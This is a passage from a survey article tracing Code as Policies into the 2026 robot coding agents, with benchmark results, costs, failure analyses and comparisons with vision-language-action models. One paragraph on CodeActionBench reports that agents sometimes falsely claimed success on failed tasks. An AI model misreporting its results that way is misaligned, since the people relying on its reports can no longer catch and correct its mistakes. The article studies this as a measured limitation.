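pick_obj('apple')
goto_pos(compost_pos, angle=compost_angle)
place_at_obj('compost bin')
```

Ordinary Python variables serve as the robot's memory here. When the person says "this is the compost bin", the program stores the robot's own position and direction, which is useful only if the robot is at the bin at that moment. Later programs can use these variables, and the last one uses them to drive back. The language model chose which stored position to use for each object, relying on its own knowledge that cans are recyclable and apples are compostable, which nobody had told the robot.

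The program is easy to read, which also exposes its weaknesses. It never checks that the can is in the gripper, so unless `pick_obj` stops the program after a failed grasp, the robot will drive to the recycling bin without the can. If somebody moves a bin after introducing it, the stored position will be wrong.

*Code as Policies* doesn't report a success rate for any of this or how many attempts the videos took. Measuring success in a kitchen was difficult but possible. *Inner Monologue* reports 120 trials with an Everyday Robots machine in an office kitchen, including some in which people deliberately made the robot's actions fail. SayCan completed 30.8% overall. A version that told the language model which objects were present and whether each action had worked completed 60.4%, although a person supplied the information about objects. Comparable trials of Code as Policies would have shown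 whether its more flexible programs also completed tasks more often.

### Drawing and table-top arms

The other physical demonstrations used a UR5e arm. With a marker attached, it followed ten spoken instructions at a whiteboard, starting with a 5-centimetre hexagon and a line to bisect it, and ending with a square around "the sweeter fruit". With a suction gripper, it followed 28 instructions involving blocks, bowls, plates, fruit and bottles. Some needed context, such as "undo that". In one playful sequence, a person asked the robot to imagine that the bowls were a volcano, a forest and an ocean, and then to build a tower in the forest. Liang says in his article for Last Week in AI that none of the demonstrated tasks appeared in the prompts. In a live demonstration described in Axios' *Unleash all this creativity* (2022), Andy Zeng told a robot that a reporter liked M&M's and that the blue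 bowl was the reporter's, and the robot put the M&M's in the blue bowl. These examples show a wide range of behaviour from one method, but they don't show how often it fails. The group acknowledges that inaccurate object detection could account for many failures on real robots. Its table-top detector, MDETR, found blocks more reliably when given the word "square". It also couldn't track identical objects, so every object on the table had to be different.

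### The limits the group stated

A generated program can respond only to what its perception functions can detect. Liang and colleagues give the example of a person who calls the robot's path "bumpy" or asks for a "more C-shaped" one. In 2022 they knew of no vision-language model that could describe a movement in those terms, so no program could check whether the path had improved.

The available control primitives impose a similar limit. The model can choose a destination for the pick-and-place function, but it can't adjust the grip if the function has no setting for it. Engineers can expose more settings, but each needs explaining in the prompt, and the group found room for only a handful. In simple cases the model can write a lower-level controller itself. In one simulation it balanced a pole on a moving cart by computing

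$$u = k_p\,\theta + k_d\,\dot{\theta}$$

where $\theta$ is the pole's angle from upright, $\dot{\theta}$ is how fast that angle is changing, and the model set both constants to 1. The cart moves left if $u$ is negative and right otherwise, which keeps it under the falling pole. This works only if the pole starts nearly upright. The model also wrote a controller that moved a simulated UR5e by setting the turning forces at its joints, but the code didn't compensate for gravity. The group notes that harder control problems may require adjusting the constants after watching the result, and Code as Policies had no way to do that.

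The programs also struggle with instructions that are much longer or more complex than the examples, or that describe the task at a different level of abstraction. Liang and colleagues expected "build a house with the blocks" to be difficult because none of the examples showed how to build a complex three-dimensional structure. A tower would be much easier because it only requires stacking.

The system can't tell whether a program is correct before running it. This matters more for a robot than for a coding benchmark, where tests can identify a correct program among many samples. On HumanEval, drawing 100 samples per problem instead of one raised the share of problems with at least one correct program from 39.8% to 95.7%. No such tests exist for an instruction that a person has just spoken, so the robot ran the model's most likely answer. Liang also lists the lack of feedback to the model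 as a drawback, because the model couldn't use a failed attempt to improve its code. The group tried using a language model to repair faulty programs, but left this step out of the experiments because it didn't always correct the mistake and sometimes changed what the function was supposed to do.

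## What later robot systems and software agents changed

In Code as Policies, the model wrote a program but received no feedback on what the robot did with it. Many of the 2026 systems that build on it use a coding agent, a language model that writes code, runs it, reads the result and revises the code over many turns. Engineers also supply fewer ready-made functions. Researchers disagree about whether the model should finish its program before the task starts or keep writing it during the task.

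### Fewer ready-made functions

A function that puts one named object on another already handles the grasp, the path and the release, so a high score may owe as much to the engineer who wrote the function as to the model that called it. To separate these contributions, *CaP-X* (Fu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models on seven simulated tasks, from lifting a cube to passing an object between two arms, with 100 trials per task in each setting.

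In the easiest setting, the functions perform whole actions and the simulator reports exact positions. The next setting keeps those functions, but software finds the objects in camera images. After that, the model gets only functions for smaller steps, such as outlining an object in an image or calculating the joint angles for a hand position. The hardest setting also removes the examples of how to use them. Average success fell as the help was reduced.

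Programs that seven of the paper's authors wrote with the same functions succeeded 88.5% of the time on average. No model matched that with a single program. The 88.5% is closer to an upper limit than to an engineer's first attempt, because the authors could run and debug their code as often as they liked. They needed a few hours for the cube tasks and two to three weeks each for inserting a peg and for the two-arm handover.

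Feedback closed much of the gap. Most models did better when they could read their program's printed output and error messages and then write more code. They did worse with text and raw camera images than with text alone. Fu and colleagues suspect this is because the models had rarely trained on code together with pictures of physical work. The best results came when a separate vision-language model described the scene in words and reported what had changed after each program. The result with raw images may already be out of date, since agents from later in 2026 inspect camera images directly and do well.

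The group combined these lessons in CaP-Agent0, which also samples several candidate programs at each turn and merges them. Using only the smaller steps, it matched or beat the human-written programs on four of the seven tasks. It never fitted a nut over a peg, and it completed the handover in 20% of trials.

*OpenRUA* (Chu, Barr and colleagues, 2026) removed almost all the special-purpose functions. It gave Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, a terminal on the robot's computer, documentation and a few starter scripts for jobs such as saving an image or sending a movement to the arm. The agent reached the sensors and motors through ROS 2, the standard software that human robot engineers use. With the Claude Opus 5 model, the agent completed 99.0% of trials on the seven CaP-X tasks. In 97% of those trials it wrote its own programs to measure the scene, and in 60% it wrote programs that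 adjusted or stopped a movement according to sensor readings.

The 99.0% result comes from a setting that CaP-X did not use. The tests ran only in simulation, which paused while the model computed its response. The agent could also look again and retry, whereas each human-written program ran unchanged. Chu and colleagues report a human average of 82.6%, lower than the figure in CaP-X, probably because the two papers average over different settings.

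The biggest improvement was on the nut task, where earlier agents had succeeded in 0 to 9% of trials and OpenRUA succeeded in all 100. Chu and colleagues credit direct access to the force sensor, which the earlier systems' functions did not expose. But *ASPIRE* (Lu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) solved the same task without changing its functions, scoring 9% with Claude Opus 4.6 and 100% with Opus 5.5. A stronger model was evidently enough to solve the task, though direct access may also help.

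### Comparison with vision-language-action models

Vision-language-action models are end-to-end networks that take both images and an instruction. Fu and colleagues compared CaP-Agent0 with three such models on LIBERO-PRO, a simulated test that takes familiar tasks and either swaps the positions of objects or changes the instruction. Two of the models, OpenVLA and π0, averaged zero throughout. The third, π0.5, did better than CaP-Agent0 in two of the six comparisons:

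| Task set | What changed | π0.5 | CaP-Agent0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object | Positions | 17% | 22% |
| Goal | Positions | 38% | 26% |
| Spatial | Positions | 20% | 12% |
| Object | Instruction | 1% | 18% |
| Goal | Instruction | 0% | 17% |
| Spatial | Instruction | 1% | 14% |

The two systems also failed in different ways, which the averages don't show. On the "goal" tasks with swapped positions, π0.5 succeeded 88 to 98% of the time on four tasks and never on the other six. Perhaps the movements it had learned for those four still worked after the swaps. CaP-Agent0's success rate ranged from 0 to 66%, and it often failed through more ordinary mistakes, such as picking out the wrong can or knocking something over while reaching for its target.

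Coding agents now lead by a wide margin on this test. OpenRUA reached 87.0% with Opus 5, and ASPIRE reached 99% across 80 tasks with Opus 5.5. Trained networks still do better on some other tests. On RoboCasa365, a set of simulated kitchen tasks, OpenRUA completed 39.4% of the tasks, while one version of the network GR00T N1.5 completed 51.1% and a system in which a coding agent calls a trained network completed 57.1%. Unlike OpenRUA, both of those systems had experience from before the test.

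Combining code with a trained network can also lower performance. *GaP* (Chen, Xie and colleagues, 2026) used a generated program to place the robot's wrist camera above the target object before a network took over. When object positions varied heavily, this raised the success rate of π0.5 from 20% to 39% and that of another network, MolmoAct2, from 20% to 66%. When the objects were in their usual places, it lowered π0.5 from 96% to 85% and MolmoAct2 from 97% to 70%. The program did best without either network, succeeding at least 95% of the time in both setups, though it had the advantage of being given information about the workspace in advance.

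Trained networks also react much faster. π0 produces a short burst of movement in about 73 milliseconds, while the models in CaP-X took roughly 7 to 24 seconds to write a program. One program covers a whole sequence of movements, so the delay matters less for stacking cubes than it would for catching a ball.

### Programs prepared in advance

Chen and colleagues designed Graph-as-Policy (GaP) for commercial jobs in which a robot repeats one task with varying objects and positions, such as packing groceries. Several agents divide the task into parts and assemble a graph. Each node is a small operation, such as finding an object or planning a grasp, and the connections carry data or conditions between nodes. The system can check that the connections fit before the robot moves. It then runs the graph in simulation, changes the parts that fail and rejects any change that lowers success or speed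 on 100 new cases. Once the graph is on the robot, no coding agent is involved, but the graph may still query a vision-language model to find objects.

In the popcorn task, the robot had to turn on a stove, put a pan of popcorn on it and turn it off. The first graph could turn the knob but couldn't handle the pan properly, and it succeeded in 33% of simulated runs. Through rehearsal, the agents changed the grasping method, aimed for the pan's handle and corrected where the pan landed. This took up to 150 minutes and raised success in simulation to 94%. The real robot then succeeded in 18 of 20 trials. GaP also fetched the right grocery item in all 25 real trials.

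Chen and colleagues acknowledge that these results fall short of what a factory needs. A single pick-and-place took 67 seconds on average, compared with an industry standard of about 7. Even a small failure rate per step also makes long tasks much less reliable. When the robot plugged a cable into seven sockets in ascending order, 32 of 35 insertions succeeded, but only two of the five full sequences did.

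ASPIRE also prepares programs in advance, but it focuses on debugging. It records the inputs, outputs and images around every function call, so the agent can find the step that went wrong. In one simulated task, the robot saw a radio on a table but couldn't reach it. The record showed that perception had worked and that the navigation planner kept rejecting destinations too close to the table, so the agent left the perception code alone and added a routine that tried other approach angles. On LIBERO-PRO, with Opus 4.6, this debugging raised average success from 14% to 62%, and a search through alternative programs raised it to 72%.

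For LIBERO-PRO, Lu and colleagues froze one program per task and ran it on 50 arrangements that the agent had not used for debugging. In one set of ten tasks, Claude Sonnet 5.5 reached 98.8% for about $12 per task, and the programs could then run again without further coding. For ASPIRE's long household tasks, the agent instead wrote each block of code after seeing the result of the previous one.

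### Writing code during the task

Jia, Lin and colleagues (2026) argue in *Agent as Policy for Robotic Manipulation* that a fixed program can't anticipate everything that may go wrong. After a failed insertion, a robot may need a closer look, a new estimate of the angle or a different approach, and a programmer using a fixed program would have to write a rule for each case beforehand. In their system, a coding agent controls the robot throughout the task. It requests images, writes programs to interpret them, moves the arm, checks the outcome and decides what to do next. A separate controller enforces limits on the robot's workspace and motion.

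The group tested this on real arms with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra model. The agent was Codex, which shares its name with the older OpenAI model behind Code as Policies. Times and costs are averages over successful trials only:

| Task | Successes | Minutes | Model cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assemble eight parts into four pairs | 8/10 | 37.2 | $16.62 |
| Build a pyramid of blocks | 10/10 | 21.6 | $11.69 |
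| Build two towers | 10/10 | 20.6 | $9.92 |
| Build a six-block tower | 9/10 | 28.2 | $14.93 |
| Turn six dice to a given number | 10/10 | 37.9 | $21.07 |
| Throw an object at a target | 9/10 | 11.1 | $8.24 |
| Fold a towel, one end at a time | 5/5 | 50.8 | $24.14 |
| Fold a towel, both ends together | 3/5 | 21.4 | $7.46 |

These tasks are much harder than moving a can, and the agent did them without rehearsal, but it is very slow. In one 48.6-minute assembly run, planning and reasoning took 68% of the time and robot movement took 24%. A faster version groups several actions into each model call and stops if a measurement or movement fails. It built the pyramid in 10.0 minutes for $4.19 and succeeded in all five trials.

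Jia and colleagues also compared their original version with GaP and ASPIRE, using the same robot and model:

| Task on the real robot | GaP | ASPIRE | Agent as Policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assemble two pairs | 0/5 | 2/5 | 5/5 |
| Assemble four pairs | 0/10 | 0/10 | 8/10 |
| Build a pyramid | 0/10 | 1/10 | 10/10 |

The group adapted both rival systems, GaP and ASPIRE, to its own robot, and the people who built those systems might have got better results. The GaP result is particularly weak evidence about fixed programs in general, because its graphs mostly failed in simulation too, succeeding in only 3 of 25 pyramid trials. ASPIRE's result is harder to dismiss. Its pyramid program worked in all 25 simulated trials, and the group refined it on the real robot before freezing it, but it succeeded in only one of ten attempts.

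The cost comparison is less favourable to fixed programs than it should be. It includes the full cost of ASPIRE's preparation, $78.13 for the pyramid, in the cost of each successful run, although a working program needs preparing only once. A reliable program at that price would have become cheaper than the original Agent as Policy by the seventh pyramid, and cheaper than the faster version by the nineteenth. ASPIRE's program wasn't reliable enough to achieve that saving here, but a reliable one could in a warehouse, where a task is repeated far more than nineteen times.

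科技日报's *AI智能体让机器人快速掌握新技能* (2026), an article in China's Science and Technology Daily, relays an announcement from the University of California, Berkeley, where much of GaP's team works, that Ambi Robotics used the wider method, "agentic robotics", to analyse parcel-sorting data and update its robots' behaviour. Tests indicated that each robot would sort more than 15,000 extra parcels a year, and the company had installed the updates on about 30% of its US fleet. The gain is modest, at roughly 41 parcels a day, or five minutes' work at 500 an hour. The article does not make clear whether the robots run GaP's graphs or whether agents only helped to revise existing software.

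The two approaches can also be combined. When Jia and colleagues let their agent save notes and programs from earlier runs, it built pyramids 18% faster with the fifth version of the notes than with the first. A robot could run a saved program for routine cases and call the agent only after a failure, but their comparison did not include such a system.

### Failures that remain

Agents still struggle when they get less help with perception. In *CodeActionBench*, Lyu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) withheld depth measurements and specialist object detectors, so the agent had to work out positions from ordinary colour images. It could choose matching points in different views and call a geometry function to calculate the distance. The group ran nine combinations of model and agent software on 25 simulated tasks, three times each.

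Success rates ranged from 2.7% to 73.3%. GPT-6 Astra did best and solved 22 of the tasks at least once. Opus 5 in Claude Code scored 45.3%, compared with 99.0% in OpenRUA. The missing depth measurements may explain some of the gap, since OpenRUA's agent relied heavily on depth, but the tasks also differed.

Of the 491 failed attempts, 280 never reached the right place, as far as the records show. Another 77 reached it but did not gain control of the object, and 122 got further but either did not finish the task or undid it. The weaker models usually failed because they did not find the right place. Astra failed only 20 times, and in 12 of those it reached the right place but then had trouble with holding, contact or placement.

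The agents also had to report whether they had succeeded. Astra wrongly reported success in 3 of its 20 failures, and Opus 5 did so in 13 of 38 with the benchmark's own agent software. False reports are a problem for any system that relies on the agent to notice a mistake and try again. Some failures have more to do with the test. In 14 OpenRUA runs, the agent opened a drawer by 62 to 136 millimetres and stopped, but the scoring program required more than 140, a threshold that wasn't in the instruction.

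### Code as an action in software

Software agents also came to act through code. Such an agent commonly names one tool and its arguments in a structured format such as JSON, and software then runs the tool and returns the result. Searching twenty files this way may take twenty calls. If the agent can write Python, a single program can loop through the files and return only the matches. In CodeAct, which Xingyao Wang and colleagues published in 2024, the model acts by writing Python and receives the results of running it. Fu and colleagues cite CodeAct as experimental evidence that code is the better format for actions.

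CodeAct's advantage is much the same as the one Liang and colleagues saw for robots in 2022, but this doesn't show that one method came from the other, so CodeAct is best described as a parallel development. The link from software agents to robots is clearer, because OpenRUA and Agent as Policy run robots with agents that companies built for software work.

Voyager, a 2023 system that plays the video game Minecraft, uses a language model to write a program for a task, runs and corrects the program, and keeps it in a growing library of skills. Code as Policies could also reuse functions it had written, but it had no such cycle of trial and correction. Fu and colleagues cite Voyager as a motivation for CaP-Agent0's library, which contains nine functions drawn from successful robot programs.

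ASPIRE, a later system that shares four authors with Voyager, keeps a library of skills that are usually repairs rather than complete programs. Each entry describes a type of failure, when the repair applies and what to do, sometimes with a sketch of the code. A second agent has to reproduce the success before an entry joins the library. With skills from 90 simulated tasks, ASPIRE completed 31% of longer tasks that it had not practised, compared with 4% for earlier coding agents.

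Some of these skills also helped on a real robot with different arms and different functions. An agent with a skill from simulation wrote a program that lifted a drinks can in 19 of 20 trials, versus 13 without it. The agent also used about a tenth as many tokens, the units of text that models process. A skill raised success at opening and closing a drawer from 0 to 11 out of 20. The agent's programs placed a bowl on a plate every time, with or without a skill.
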